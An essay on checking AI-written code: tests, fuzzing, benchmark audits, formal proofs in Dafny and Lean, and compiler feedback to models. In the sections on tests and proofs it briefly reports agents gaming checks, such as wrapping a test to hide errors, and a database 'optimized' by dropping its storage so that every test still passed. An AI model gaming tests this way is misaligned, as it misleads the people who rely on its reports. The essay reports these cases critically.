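Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to help rewrite giflib, a library that reads GIF images, from C to Rust. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, gives the details. Google's engineers gave the roughly 3,000 lines of C code to the company's Gemini model and asked for Rust code with the same interface, so that other programs could use it without changes. People had to correct some of the result, especially where Rust and C exchange data. The engineers then compared the two versions on more than 30 million real GIF files, using Gemini to repair the Rust code, to make sure the images matched bit for bit.

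If those files are a random sample of the GIFs Google handles, and the final version matched on all of them, the rule of three puts the share of mismatches below one in ten million. That is very good for an image library, though at a billion images a day it would still allow up to a hundred mismatches daily.

The engineers also ran a fuzzer for six days and 200 million iterations. It exposed two faults, both in the original C code. One was an unusual case that the decompression code handled badly. The other, introduced by an earlier patch to giflib, could let the program write outside its memory. An outside researcher later reported this second fault as a security vulnerability, but by then Google had switched to the Rust version. So when the old and new versions of a program behave differently, the fault may be in the old one, and an agent told to copy it exactly would copy its bugs.

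After the switch, Google removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which made the slowest requests faster. Rust's memory safety, which the compiler enforces, justified removing them. Matching results on test images, however many, could not have done so, because an attacker's file might look like none of those images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) adds that the new version runs as fast as the old one and that AI translations still need human oversight.

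Traffic to Anthropic's Messages API, the service through which customers and the company's own apps reach Claude, had grown about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and the fall of 2026. Anthropic wanted to move the service from Python to Rust to save processor time. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but getting it ready for real customers took months of testing and human review, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). The finished service uses about 70% less processor time per request.

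Anthropic used the Python version to check the Rust one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. An established method, which GitHub described in 2016 for a library called Scientist, makes such comparisons on live traffic. It runs both versions on a customer's request, returns the old version's answer and records any difference. The inputs come from real use, as the rule of three requires, and customers don't suffer if the new version is wrong.

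Live comparison takes some care, though. If a request charges a credit card, running it twice must not charge the card twice. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so an engineer has to separate those differences from the ones caused by the new code. Live comparison also can't check a new feature, because the old program has no matching output to compare.

Anthropic's Messages API is perhaps the best example of why people rely on tests. Anthropic chose Rust, which has a strict compiler, for the new service, but still needed months to establish that it did what the old one did, because a compiler could not identify which quirks customers relied on.

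### Bugs that tests miss

At a NATO conference in 1969, Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." This is still true of large test suites. Anthropic reports that the JavaScript tool Bun passed its entire existing test suite after Claude translated it to Rust, but nineteen regressions surfaced later. One reason is that tests can't find faults in code they never run. *RustAssure* (2025), a paper on AI translation from C to Rust, reports that unit tests leave significant parts of large programs untested.

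Fuzzers are much better at finding bugs, but they miss some too. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google regularly uses to find vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities, and BigSleep, a system based on a language model, found 45. The overlap was only 25%. Groß thinks this comparison underestimates the overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at roughly 60%. Even at the higher figure, each tool missed many vulnerabilities that the other could find, and Groß recommends using both.

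Defenders of testing can reply that users mostly care about the failures they meet, and that tests on real inputs measure how common those are. A shop whose page fails for one customer in ten million has more important problems to fix. They can add that a proof can't replace these tests, because nobody has written a specification that includes every quirk of a live service. I find both replies convincing for ordinary faults, but neither helps much with security, where an attacker may need only one rare input.

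### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

An agent that misreads a task can write a test with the same mistake. Suppose the shop's sale covers orders over $100, but the agent reads this as $100 or more. Its function charges $50 for an order of exactly $100, its test checks for $50, and the test passes. An agent can also produce expected values by copying its own code's output. Such a test will catch later changes, but it can't show that the original code was wrong.

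The best remedy is an oracle that doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the task. The oracle was the old Python service for the Messages API and, for NumPy, the mathematical fact that a Wald distribution contains only positive numbers. A second agent could write the tests without seeing the code, although two copies of the same model may well misread a request in the same way. People can also review the tests instead of the program. A shop manager who can't read the pricing function can still see that a $100 order should not cost $50.

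A test may also have a fault unrelated to the task. The agent that Maaz and colleagues built once wrote a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent reviewed its work, it removed the wrapping, and the test failed, exposing a real bug. Review by the same agent is a weaker defence against deliberate cheating on tests.

### Tests that reject correct work

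Tests can also fail code that is correct. The best evidence on how often tests are wrong comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies long used to compare their models. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code but not the tests. Its solution has to pass the tests that came with the original human fix, and older tests that check that everything else still works.

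OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of solving the problem. One task from the pylint project was to make a program take account of Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests were too broad and checked for things that nobody had asked for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The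 remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, even if all the others are sound. These flaws remained even though OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such flaws, and three experts had reviewed every task.

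Narrow tests do less harm in everyday work because the agent can usually see them. It would read the error about `get_annotation` and rename its function. The benchmark hides its tests, so a model can only guess the name or reproduce it from its training data. OpenAI found signs that models were reproducing training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them used information from the release notes of a later version of the software.

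OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work can pass. Human reviewers chose this flaw more often than any other for 9.4% of the tasks, while the review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, at least a tenth of the benchmark must consist of broken tasks that those models passed.

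## The case for machine-checked proofs

Passing many tests shows that a program is unlikely to fail often, but a proof can rule out a failure completely. Until recently, hardly anyone used proofs because they took too much work. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, expects AI to make them part of ordinary programming (*Prediction*, 2025). He thinks writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models. A model may produce nonsense, but the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is also small, so it is very hard to get an invalid proof past it. People could then read the specification and ignore the code, as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

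Retrying is much safer with a proof checker than with tests. Suppose a model gets a difficult function right in one attempt out of 20, and the tests wrongly accept one in ten of its faulty versions. In 200 attempts, the model writes 10 correct programs, which all pass, and 190 faulty ones, of which 19 pass, so about two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong. If the model must also supply a proof, and produces a correct program with a valid proof in one attempt out of 20, it has a 99% chance of at least one success after 90 attempts. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so they use only computing time.

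Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and works at Amazon Web Services, starts his argument in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) with the amount of code that nobody has verified. His example is a C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines and can compile Linux, but nobody had proved it correct. An earlier C compiler, CompCert, has a proof, which took specialists many years of work.

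De Moura also argues that proofs about separate components can be combined to show that the components work together. If one proof shows that a sorting function returns an ordered list, and another shows that a search function works on any ordered list, the checker can confirm that the search works on the sort's output. Passing unit tests for each function wouldn't establish that. A reader in a forum thread on de Moura's essay calls the argument a mistake. The argument holds only if the first proof establishes everything the second one assumes. If the search also needs the list to fit in memory, and nobody has proved that it does, the combination can still fail.

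Kleppmann accepts that someone still has to get the specification right, which takes expertise and careful thought. But he says writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI could help by translating specifications into ordinary language. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise find that specifications become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

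### Jane Street's change of mind

For 25 years, the trading firm Jane Street told people it wasn't interested in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking software. In 2026 it announced that it was building a team to work on them. Jane Street still thinks it was mostly right before, because proofs cost too much for even its most critical software. Coding agents have since changed both the costs and the benefits of proofs.

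Models make proofs less work to write by handling the tedious parts. A programmer often knows why a system works but not how to express that reasoning in a form a proof assistant will accept, and a model can supply the technical knowledge. Jane Street finds that people still have to guide a model through a complex proof. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the software company Galois similarly finds that Claude completes many difficult steps alone but needs an expert to act as its project manager.

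The benefits of machine-checked proofs have grown because people now spend a lot of time reviewing agents' code, which is often overcomplicated and full of odd bugs. Proofs could replace some of this review, and they would also give agents more feedback.

Jane Street values tests, but it has found that its agents benefit greatly from universal guarantees, which hold for every possible run of a program. One example is a guarantee against cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website passes an attacker's script on to other visitors' browsers. A test can try a few hundred malicious comments, but a programmer can cover all of them by using types that make it impossible to put a visitor's text on a page without first making it harmless. Jane Street hopes that proofs will extend this kind of guarantee to properties that its types can't express.

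The OCaml language lets programmers bypass its type checks with functions such as `Obj.magic`, which tells the compiler to treat a value as having any type the programmer likes. Jane Street can ban these functions from most of its code. Where it needs one, a proof could show that that particular use is safe.

Jane Street's decision is good evidence that the economics have changed, since the firm had every reason to know what proofs used to cost. But the firm was announcing a plan rather than reporting results, and it has unusual advantages. It controls its own version of OCaml, and its programmers complain when new type features arrive too slowly.

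### How a solver checks a loop

Dafny is a programming language built for verification, and Verus is a tool that does similar work for Rust. In both, the programmer writes a contract next to the code. The contract lists what a function may assume about its input and what it guarantees about its output. This Dafny function finds the largest number in an array:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
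  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line specifies that the array must not be empty. The two `ensures` lines specify that no element is larger than the result `m`, and that `m` is in the array. Without the second `ensures` line, a function that returned the largest number plus one would meet the contract.

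The code sets `m` to the first element and goes through the rest, replacing `m` whenever it finds a larger one. A checker can't follow every run, because the loop can repeat any number of times. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that `m` is the largest of the first `i` elements. On the array [4, 9, 2], `m` is 4 when `i` is 1, and 9 when `i` is 2 or 3.

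Dafny turns the code, the contract and the invariant into logical conditions. The main ones are:

1. The invariant holds at the start. When `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`, `m` is the largest of the first one element.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Assume that `m` is the largest of the first `i` elements. If `a[i]` is larger than `m`, it is larger than everything before it, and it becomes the new `m`. Otherwise `m` is still the largest. Either way, `m` is now the largest of the first `i + 1`.
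3. The invariant gives the promised result at the end. The loop stops only when `i` has reached the length of the array, so `m` is the largest element of the whole array.

Dafny also has to prove that the code never reads outside the array and that the loop ends. The loop ends because `i` gets closer to the array's length on every pass.

An SMT solver then looks for values that would make a condition false. If the programmer had typed `<` instead of `>` in the `if` line, the second condition would fail for the array [3, 5], because `m` would stay at 3 after the loop had passed the 5. No such values exist for the correct code, so Dafny accepts the function for arrays of every length.

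If the programmer leaves out the invariants, Dafny rejects this code even though it is correct, because the solver then has no information about `m` after the loop. Finding good invariants is often the hardest part of using such tools, and a model can attempt it again and again. Verus needs the same kind of invariant and also requires the programmer to show that no calculation exceeds the range of Rust's fixed-size integers.

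### Building a proof in steps

In Lean and Rocq, the author builds the proof in steps instead of leaving the whole argument to a solver. The function below also looks for the largest number. It goes through a list and keeps the largest so far in `m`, so `largest 4 [9, 2]` is 9.

```
def largest (m : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | []      => m
  | x :: xs => largest (max m x) xs

theorem at_least_start (xs : List Nat) : ∀ m, m ≤ largest m xs := by
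  induction xs with
  | nil => intro m; exact Nat.le_refl m
  | cons x xs ih =>
    intro m
    exact Nat.le_trans (Nat.le_max_left m x) (ih (max m x))
```

The theorem states that the result is never smaller than the number the function started with. The proof that no element of the list is larger than the result relies mainly on this fact.

The `induction` step splits the proof into two cases, and Lean displays what remains to be proved in each. For an empty list, the function returns `m`, and `m` is at most itself. For a list that starts with `x` and continues with `xs`, the author may use `ih`, the assumption that the theorem holds for the shorter list `xs`. The last line joins two inequalities. `m` is at most the larger of `m` and `x`, and by `ih` this larger value is at most the final result.

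Lean's kernel then checks the complete proof. Dafny users have to trust a much larger program, the solver, as well as the code that produces the conditions it checks. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) adds that people can export Lean's proofs and check them with separate programs.

Machine-checked proofs require the author to explain much more, but Lean's developers have been reducing this extra work. Slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, describe a tactic called `grind`, which borrows ideas from SMT solvers. It collects established facts and merges expressions known to be equal. The slides compare tactics to moves in a game. Stronger moves make proofs shorter, and shorter proofs are easier for a model to find and better for training the next model.

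### What proofs have cost

People have usually judged how much work proofs take by seL4, the core of an operating system, which had a complete proof by 2009. According to Kleppmann, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years (Jane Street says 25 person-years). That is 23 lines of proof and half a day of expert work for every line of code. At this rate, proving the 3,000 lines of C in giflib, the image library that Google moved to Rust, would take one specialist almost seven years.

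Kleppmann points out that for most software, bugs cost less than proofs did. Companies also had little reason to pay for proofs when users suffered from the bugs.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how far models can replace the specialists. They collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write a program and a proof for each. A checking program first looked for known tricks, such as Lean's "sorry", and then ran the proof checker. If an attempt failed, the model saw the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all.

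*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has only 77 tasks, all classical algorithms, but it gives each task the same contract in all three languages.

| Language | Vericoding benchmark, September 2025 | AlgoVeri, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 40.3% |
| Verus | 44% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 27% | 7.8% |

The vericoding results alone can't show that Lean is harder for models, because almost two thirds of the benchmark's Lean tasks came from a collection that the researchers did not translate into the other languages. AlgoVeri removes that difference, and the languages still rank in the same order. Zhao and colleagues found that models could concentrate on the algorithm's logic in Dafny but kept getting stuck on language details in Verus and Lean. Feedback helped some models much more than others. Google's Gemini 3 tripled its success rate in Dafny by repairing its failed attempts,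 but OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS soon stopped improving.

Both sets of scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they were changing fast even at the time. On tasks where a model only had to verify a Dafny program that someone else had written, Bursuc and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The scores also come from models that had a few attempts at each task, whereas an agent can work on one proof for days. By the fall of 2026, agents were proving theorems about entire compiled programs in Lean and Rocq, the kind of tool in which models had scored worst.

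### Proofs about 123 libraries

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published the largest of these projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software.

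Anthropic used the libraries' existing fuzz tests as the starting point for its specifications. A fuzz test for a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, might pass the input to the library, convert the result back to text and then release the memory. The fuzzer runs this small program on as many inputs as it can. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem is that the same program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if some condition is false, so a fuzz test that asserts more gives a stronger theorem.

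Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these fuzz tests, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so these proofs are even longer relative to program size than seL4's. They also establish much less, because most of Claude's theorems show only that nothing goes badly wrong, whereas seL4's proof shows that it does what its specification requires.

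Anthropic's project saved human work. It produced 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines per person-year, and at that speed 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a specialist would probably have found much shorter proofs.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that made it write past the end of a block of memory on certain inputs. Attempting a proof is a good way to find such bugs because the attempt gets stuck at exactly the case where the claim being proved is false. Claude also wrote fixes for the bugs. In a separate proof, it showed that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published description, which is more than showing that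 the code doesn't crash.

The theorems apply only to programs that run on a RISC-V processor, in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover library functions that the library's fuzz tests never call. Claude failed to prove some of the targets it attempted, and Anthropic has published the specifications for those.

The most important of these limits is that the proofs cover only code compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and the proofs do not formally apply to the versions compiled for those. They are still good evidence about those versions, since a memory error in the source code would usually show up on RISC-V too.

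Other groups have since begun to remove this limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a complete x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. One of glibc's routines for comparing text shows why x86 is harder. The version for the processor in question has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, whereas the RISC-V version in musl, the simpler library that Anthropic used, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The project reached this result in about six weeks. The theorem assumes one processor model and does not rule out a crash while glibc is starting up.

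In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. They worked on ARM code, which runs on nearly all phones. One of the properties they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover sessions and messages between two people, not the whole library.

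This project shows how far people can follow Kleppmann's idea of reading the specification instead of the code in a real system. Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof that the agents wrote, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people do have to trust, including a description of how the processor behaves. That is still a lot to read, but as Malte Leip argues about his own project, the processor has to be described only once, because every later proof can reuse the description.

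### Finding bugs without a finished proof

A company can benefit from formal methods before it has proved anything about its finished code. Boris Cherny, who leads development of Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to describe one of the company's software kits in Lean. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes, which fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that appear only when events happen in a certain order). They stress that this doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

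Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that the company began when it had only a design document. Category Labs develops software for the blockchain Monad and wanted to make sure that accounts could always pay their transaction fees. Within a few weeks, the attempt to prove this in Rocq had exposed a mistake in the design, before anyone had written code that contained it. The company later also proved that the C++ function matched the design.

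### Using proofs to make programs faster

People usually think of proofs as something that slows programming down. De Moura thinks they can also make programs faster, and his example is lean-zip, a project led by the mathematician Kim Morrison. A general-purpose AI model rewrote the zlib compression library in Lean and passed its test suite. It then proved that for any data under one gigabyte and every compression level,

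decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Agents then tried one optimization after another, and Lean checked the proof after each change. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that lean-zip compressed a 212 MB set of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust version took 5.77 seconds. Some other libraries were even faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

De Moura calls proofs guardrails because they let an agent try changes that a careful engineer would consider too risky. A week earlier, Ben Lorica had written about a coding agent that worked without them. It made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test.

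The proof does not show that lean-zip compresses well. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the equation above and be extremely fast. The agents therefore also needed benchmarks to measure speed and file size. The proof also does not cover the software that runs Lean programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how kirancodes found a memory error in that software by fuzzing lean-zip.

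It is also hard to tell how much of the speed came from the proof. The agents might have found the same optimizations with a good test suite and the original zlib as an oracle. But lean-zip does show that agents can keep a proof working through a long series of changes, which matters because proofs used to take a lot of work to maintain as well as to write.

### Whether proofs make Rust's checks unnecessary

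If a proof shows that the compiled program never misuses memory, Rust's borrow checker adds nothing to that guarantee. The proof also covers compiler bugs, which Rust's checks do not. An agent could then write in whatever language gives the fastest program, or skip ordinary programming languages altogether. An engineer writing for zkSecurity has Claude Code write RISC-V instructions directly, without any Rust or C, and prove them correct in Lean. The engineer had wanted to try this since reading a paper on the idea about ten years earlier, but writing the proofs by hand was too much work.

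The reply is that types make proofs cheaper. Suppose a function receives the locations of two numbers, `a` and `b`, and runs these lines:

```
*a = 1;
*b = 2;
```

Suppose a function writes 1 to location `a` and then 2 to location `b`. In C, `a` will hold 2 afterwards if both names refer to the same location. A proof that `a` still holds 1 must therefore assume that the locations differ, and the proof of any code that calls the function must show that they do. A large program has thousands of such cases. In Rust, the compiler doesn't allow two mutable references to the same data, so the locations are known to differ before the proof starts.

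SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows. Microsoft says its engineers write new algorithms for it in safe Rust and then verify them in Lean. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into a form they can verify in Lean. Jane Street lists ownership rules among many possible changes to its own programming language, because such rules could make some proofs easier.

Rust's rules also make proofs harder for models to write. In AlgoVeri, models did worse in Verus than in Dafny, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to Verus's memory requirements. But Dafny manages memory automatically, as slower languages do, so it doesn't suit programs that must control their own memory. For those programs, the alternative to Rust is usually C or machine code, where the proof has to establish memory safety without the compiler's help.

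Most projects will also contain plenty of code that nobody has proved anything about. A compiler checks that code too, within seconds. It also lets an agent fix a type error before spending hours on a proof.

Signal's Rust library may help settle how much work Rust's types save in verification. Google's agents verified the library's machine code, while Signal Shot, a joint project of Signal, the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, is using Aeneas to verify the Rust source. If both groups publish how much work their proofs took, people will be able to compare the two approaches on the same software.

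## Does compiler feedback make models write better code?

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 compile and 45 work correctly. If the compiler is used only as a filter, it discards the 40 that don't compile and leaves 45 correct programs out of 60, which is useful but doesn't improve the model's code. If the compiler's error messages also help the model fix some of those 40, the number of correct programs rises above 45. Supporters of strict languages claim both benefits. Experiments that count a program as correct if it passes their tests mostly support the second claim, although the messages do far more to make programs compile than to make them correct.

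A compiler can check each small piece of code as the model produces it, or it can check a half-written or finished program. Coding agents normally use it only on the finished program.

### Checking each token

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, the software checks each token it draws, and draws again if that token would make a valid program impossible.

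Earlier versions of this method mostly enforced grammar. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, extended it to types, because type errors caused 94% of the compile errors in their models' TypeScript code and grammar mistakes caused only 6%. GitHub cites the 94% figure in favour of typed languages.

An ordinary compiler can't do this job because it would reject almost any unfinished program. In one example, a model is writing a function that decides whether a piece of text is a whole number. It has already converted the text to a number called `num`, and its last line so far is:

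```
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` needs text, but `num` is a number. After `parseInt(num`, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which is syntactically valid but does not compile. Continuing with `.toString()` would have converted `num` to text, so the checker has to work out whether any continuation could produce the required type.

The software uses a prefix automaton, which reads the program character by character. The automaton's state records the current place in the grammar, the types of the variables so far and the type required at the current position. From every state the automaton can reach, there is some way to finish a well-typed program. The software rejects any token that doesn't lead to such a state.

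The checker decides which states to allow by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From "number", the operation `.toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text". So the model may write a dot after `num`, but not a comma. Some operations produce ever more complicated types, and the search ignores most of these so that it always ends. This blocks some valid programs, but any program the method completes is well typed.

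Mündler and colleagues tried this with six open models on two sets of short programming exercises. When the models wrote functions from a description, compile errors fell by 75% on one set and 56% on the other, but the number of correct programs rose by only 3.5%. That number rose by 5% when the models translated Python into TypeScript, and by 37% when they repaired programs that had failed to compile.

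The first two gains are small because few of the programs had compile errors even without type constraints. On the first set, 17 of 636 attempts (2.7%) by Qwen2.5 32B, one of the best of the six models, failed to compile. Removing every compile error could therefore have raised its score by at most 2.7 percentage points, and type constraints raised it by 2.2, from 79.6% to 81.8%. The repair task had more room for improvement because it consisted entirely of programs that didn't compile.

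The experiment's design also favoured the constraints. Mündler and colleagues applied them only when an unconstrained attempt had failed to compile. A program that doesn't compile is always wrong, so a second attempt could only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same six models with the constraints applied from the start and got the opposite result. In almost every comparison, the models wrote correct programs more often without constraints. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the first set of exercises without constraints and 72.3% with them. For the smallest model at the most random setting, constraints raised the share of programs that compiled from 83.3% to 87.6%, but not the share that were correct.

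The constraints did harm because the checker covers only part of TypeScript. In one exercise, the unconstrained model called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. The checker doesn't allow calls to functions that haven't been defined yet. With constraints, the model wrote `is`, the checker blocked the rest of the name, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that does something else, so the program compiled but was wrong. In other runs, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time. Biagiola and colleagues found that the checker would have blocked 982 of 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model had written without constraints.

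Constraints did help when the checker covered the whole language. For TOML, a simple format for configuration files, a complete grammar checker raised the number of correct answers by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. So the method suits small models and simple languages best. A project that uses constraints for TypeScript should let the model write without them first, as Mündler and colleagues did. Most companies that sell access to the strongest models don't reveal the full token probabilities, so their customers can't add constraints themselves.

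### Checking a half-written program

Four of the researchers behind type-constrained decoding have since developed a method that works with any model and uses the ordinary Rust compiler. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, give an example much like this one, in which the model has just written the last dot:

```
fn strip_header(msg: &mut String) -> String {
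    let tag = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    let urgent = tag.
```

Here `tag` is a reference to the first four characters of a message, and `drain` then removes them. Rust forbids any use of `tag` after that, so nothing the model adds can make this function compile. But if someone ran the compiler now, it would report that the function is unfinished.

A "sealor" solves this by turning the partial program into a complete one:

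```
fn strip_header(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    &tag;
    hole()
}
```

The placeholder `hole()` can have whatever type the surrounding code needs, so it doesn't cause a type error. The compiler now reports the real problem, that the code changes the message while `tag` still refers to it. The software stops the model, shows it the partial program with the error, and has it start again. This time the model can make `tag` a copy of the four characters.

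Constrained decoding cannot take back a token, so it must not let a fatal mistake through. A missed error matters less when the model can start again, because a later check will catch it. A false alarm is worse, since the model would throw away good code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore designed the sealor to avoid false alarms. For example, it ignores a call to a function that doesn't exist yet until the file is finished, so an early call to `isPalindrome` would not trigger a false alarm.

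The researchers proved two theorems about the sealor in Lean, for a small language that models Rust's ownership rules. The first is that the sealor never causes the compiler to reject a partial program that the model could still complete. The second is that when the model has just finished a statement, the compiler accepts the sealed program only if a valid completion exists. For Rust itself, the researchers give only informal arguments. The theorems cover only whether the compiler accepts a program, so they don't guarantee that the error message describes the model's real mistake.

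Researchers tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, on translating C libraries into Rust and on writing small programs that used recently changed libraries. Without compiler feedback, an average of 65.9% of the programs failed to compile. Feedback on finished programs reduced this to 20.7%, and adding checks while the models were writing reduced it to 13.1%.

Earlier checks also gave the models clearer messages. A mistake near the top of a file can cause dozens of errors further down. Reports on finished files listed 13.8 errors on average, compared with 5.5 for reports during writing. The earlier reports typically arrived three lines after the mistake instead of 89, and the models spent less time on code they would have to discard.

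Checking code as the model wrote it gave the highest share of correct programs in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and task, but many of these gains were small. On the translation task, Kimi K2.7 improved from 39.9% to 53.9%, while Claude Opus 4.8 improved only from 61.0% to 62.3%. The smallest model got worse on the other task, falling from 48.3% to 41.7%. After an error, weaker models often wrote the same faulty beginning again.

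The researchers chose tasks that produce many compile errors. For translation, they used only the 20 libraries out of 100 that two of the best models had failed to translate without help. Compiler feedback probably matters less in everyday work, where more programs compile the first time.

### Checking the finished program

*HELIOS* (2026) tested a compile-and-repair loop on decompilation, which means recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The table compares its results for the model Gemini 2.0 Flash with averages over the 14 combinations in the Rust experiment. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

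| Task and feedback | Compiles | Correct | Correct, of those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, none | 34.1% | 26.4% | 77% |
| Rust, on finished programs | 79.3% | 59.5% | 75% |
| Rust, also during writing | 86.9% | 63.0% | 73% |
| Decompilation, none | 64.9% | 46.4% | 71% |
| Decompilation, on finished programs | 96.0% | 58.4% | 61% |

In the Rust experiment, feedback more than doubled the share of correct programs, which a filter could not have done. But among the programs that compiled, the share that were correct fell slightly. That share fell further in decompilation, where feedback made another 31% of the programs compile but only another 12% correct. Feedback therefore seems to help by getting more programs to compile, and not to make the model much better at the logic. The additional programs that compile probably come from harder tasks, though, so a nearly steady share in the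 last column may hide some improvement in the logic.

*HELIOS* suggests that feedback could also improve the logic, because a model fixing a missing declaration or a mismatched type often has to reconsider the surrounding code and may correct other mistakes there. The table can't show how often this happens, partly because models with feedback also got more attempts. In the Rust experiment they had up to 20 rounds of repair, so some of their success may have come simply from trying again.

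Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, come closer to isolating the effect of the messages. They took ten correct programs in a small typed language used for teaching and made six broken versions of each, with one type error apiece. In one version, for instance, the code subtracts a number from a tree instead of from the tree's height. An agent then tried to repair each program with one of four kinds of feedback:

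- the two types that conflict, usually without a location
- the conflict and the place where the type checker noticed it
- the conflict and every expression that the checker was working through when it failed
- no type checking, only the results of failed tests

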